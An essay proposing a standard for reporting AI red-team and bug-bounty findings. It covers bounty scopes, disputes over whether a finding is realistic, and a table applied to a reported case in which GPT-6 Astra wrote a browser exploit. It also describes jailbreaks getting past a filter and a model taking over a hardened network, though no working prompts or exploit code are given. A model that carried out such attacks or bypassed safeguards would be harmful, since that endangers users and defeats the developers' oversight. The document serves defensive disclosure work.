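When a red team and a developer disagree about a finding, the developer usually decides. Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws through bug bounties, whose rules determine which configurations and results qualify. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5 in 2025 offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the bounty's test questions. Someone who got nine answers would have found a serious weakness but wouldn't have won the prize. Participants also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public could learn only what OpenAI chose to release.

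Google set a different scope when it opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It paid for attacks that made a product take harmful actions, such as sending out a user's private data, but not for jailbreaks that only produced forbidden text, which it asked people to report through the product itself. Such a rule can be reasonable, since disputes about offensive text are much harder to settle than disputes about stolen data. But a report outside a bounty's scope may still describe a real flaw.

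According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. They recommended a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They also listed open research questions, including how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used.

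One answer to that question, suggested by CVSS, is that the model's developer could rate a jailbreak for the most exposed configuration it considers reasonable, and each customer could then adjust the rating. A jailbreak that makes a model ignore its instructions might be a nuisance for a company whose chatbot gives opening hours, but it would be much more serious for the pharmacy, whose assistant can change prescription records.

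The DEF CON hacker convention tried another way of settling disputes in August 2024. There, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and could win money by showing that its published documentation needed to change. This gave both sides a shared standard, because a participant had to show only that a result conflicted with what the institute had said about the model or revealed something users needed to know, not that it was dangerous in the abstract.

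The approach has two weaknesses. The panel of judges came from the institute's own safety programme. Also, if a finding counts as a flaw only when it contradicts the documentation, a developer can avoid such findings by promising very little. The Common Criteria have a similar weakness, because a developer chooses which threats its product claims to resist. Vague documentation would be less of a problem if the judges also treated a missing statement about configuration as a flaw.

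### What recent reports disclose

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra discloses a lot about the configurations OpenAI tested, including which jailbreak results came from a model without production safeguards. The company's announcement repeated one of those figures without that detail. Most people will read only the announcement, so the configuration has to be stated wherever the figure appears.

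AISI did this better with Zero Energy by putting the main limitation in the abstract of its technical report. But it couldn't provide a second result with the missing defenders and the network's outer defences restored.

Irregular published a shorter account of its own tests of Astra. On its main set of hacking challenges, which use real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular doesn't say how many times each model tried each challenge, how much it could spend, or whether its safeguards were on. The comparison is informative if both models had the same number of tries and the same spending limit, but Astra's score means little on its own without the number of tries.

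Readers could also mistake the difficulty labels, which are predictions, for measurements, as they could with the "near-superhuman" label for KataGo. Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it predicted they would be, and its predictions don't seem to match these models' results. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, and Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

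Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". A few months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. Both results may be right, because the targets were different and AISI allowed runs that lasted for days. But Irregular didn't publish its time limits or define "fully hardened", so outside readers can't tell why the results differ.

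### A one-page standard

Most of what a reader needs could fit on one page. The table below combines the official guidance with lessons from the disputes over KataGo, jailbreak rates and staged scenarios. Items marked "Inferred" come only from the disputes.

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which claim the result supports: that a weakness exists, that the model has a capability, that a safeguard holds, that harm is likely in use, or that one system is safer than another. Which users it concerns. | Purpose and users: ISED. Choice of claim: inferred. |
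| Target | Model version, system prompt, settings and tools. Which safeguards were on. Route of access and date. | Version and settings: ISED. Safeguards: AI Security Institute. Route and date: inferred. |
| Differences from deployment | Every known difference, and whether it makes the attack easier or harder. | List of differences: EU Code. Direction: inferred. |
| Attacker | Who the attacker is, and what they want, know and can reach. Whether such a person could reach the tested configuration. | Type of attacker and assumptions: AI Security Institute. The rest: inferred. |
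| Budget | Tries per request, time, money and accounts. How many versions of the attack the team tried. | Number of tries: ISED. Time: the example safety case. The rest: inferred. |
| Results with parts restored | The success rate as tested, then with the missing parts back in place, with the number of attempts and the uncertainty for each. | Uncertainty: ISED. Restoring parts: mostly inferred, though the EU Code requires a comparison of risk with and without safeguards. |
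| Limits | What the test can't show, how reliable the judging was, and what interest the testers have in the result. Which changes would make it out of date. | ISED and the EU Code. |

For each difference between the test and real deployment, the report should include a separate entry on whether the difference exaggerated or understated the danger, because a single test can do both. In Zero Energy, the missing security team made the attack easier, while the lack of real users gave the models fewer ways to break in. A reader who saw only a list of differences might assume that they all exaggerated the danger.

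Not every report needs the whole page. A student who has found one jailbreak and claims only that it exists needs to describe the target and give the developer enough detail to reproduce it. If the student also claims that ordinary criminals will use the jailbreak, the budget matters much more. A developer who claims that a safeguard holds should fill in everything.

### Filling it in for one test

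Irregular's finding about a web browser is a good example for the form because Irregular disclosed the most important difference from ordinary use.

| Item | What Irregular published |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-6 Astra can find an unknown flaw in the part of a browser that runs code from web pages, and can write an exploit that runs its own code there. |
| Target | GPT-6 Astra and a "common browser". No model settings, and nothing on whether the model's safeguards were on. |
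| Differences from deployment | The browser's sandbox was off, which makes the attack easier. No other differences listed. |
| Attacker | Not described. The model had a goal it could check, with no planted flaw and no route to follow. |
| Budget | Not stated for this finding. Across the main set of challenges, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token. |
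| Results with parts restored | None. Irregular says a full attack would also need a way out of the sandbox. |
| Limits | The flaw alone wouldn't fully compromise a browser with ordinary settings. Irregular withheld technical details because the flaw may still be present in people's browsers. It worked with OpenAI on the tests but doesn't say who paid for them. |

One confirmed exploit is enough to support the claim in the first row. The blank entries matter for stronger claims, such as that a member of the public could get Astra to write the exploit. If the model needed hundreds of expensive runs, attackers with little money would be less of a concern than well-funded ones.

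Irregular could report most of the missing details without helping an attacker. No one could locate the flaw from the number of runs, their cost or the state of the model's safeguards.

### Secrecy and limited access

Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep parts of a configuration secret. The simplest test is whether an attacker could use the information. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the pharmacy should assume that attackers already know it has a filter, so reporting that the filter was on would barely help them, but publishing the exact prompts that got past it would give everyone a working attack.

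ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The pharmacy could publish its 1.5 per cent success rate with the number of attempts and the safeguards that were on. It would send the three successful prompts to the model's supplier. It should not disclose that its filter depends on a particular line in the system prompt until it has fixed that weakness.

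Secrecy also makes it harder to check a developer's claims. If OpenAI reports that a safeguard stopped an attack but won't describe the safeguard, readers have to trust its judgement. Outside evaluators can help if they see the details and publish their own conclusions. The Code has a similar provision, which requires developers to give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over what they publish.

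Outsiders often can't find out which configuration they tested. Someone who attacks the pharmacy chain's website through an ordinary account doesn't know which filter it uses or whether the system prompt changed overnight. They should be able to write "unknown" for these details without having their report rejected. They can still record the date, the type of account, the exact messages and the number of failures, which may be enough for the chain to look up the configuration in its records.

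Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation can slow down a release, although it can also save time later by making information easier to find. The burden is heaviest for small teams, who may not report a flaw at all if the reporting form is too long. A developer could reduce this burden by having its software automatically attach the model version and settings to every report.

### When "unrealistic" becomes an excuse

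The main risk of a configuration standard is that developers can easily use it to dismiss bad news. Every test differs from deployment somehow, so a company that wants to ignore a finding can always point to a difference. It can also change its filter after receiving a report and then say, accurately, that the attack doesn't work on its product.

A fair rule would be that anyone who calls a result unrealistic must name the difference that matters and explain how it would change the result. If they control the part missing from the test, they should also restore it and rerun the attack. The pharmacy can't reject a finding just because the tester used an unusual temperature setting, since it can try the attack on the real website in an afternoon. A student who tested the bare model can't do that and shouldn't have to prove what the hidden filter would have done, but also shouldn't claim that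 the attack works on the website.

The date of the test helps readers interpret attacks that stop working after a fix. If an attack worked on Monday and the company changed its filter on Tuesday, the report was correct about Monday's product. The company should get credit for the fix, and it should check whether a new version of the attack gets through.

Developers who have signed the EU Code have committed to letting testers use the least protected version of a model where appropriate, so they can hardly object to a capability result only because the safeguards were off.

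Red teams can also misuse configuration by always choosing the settings that make a model look worst. Developers may then spend money on protections they don't need and stop taking the team's reports seriously. The example safety case warns that overly cautious tests risk "crying wolf". A tester who reports the worst case should also report the result for the configuration most people use, or say that nobody has measured it.
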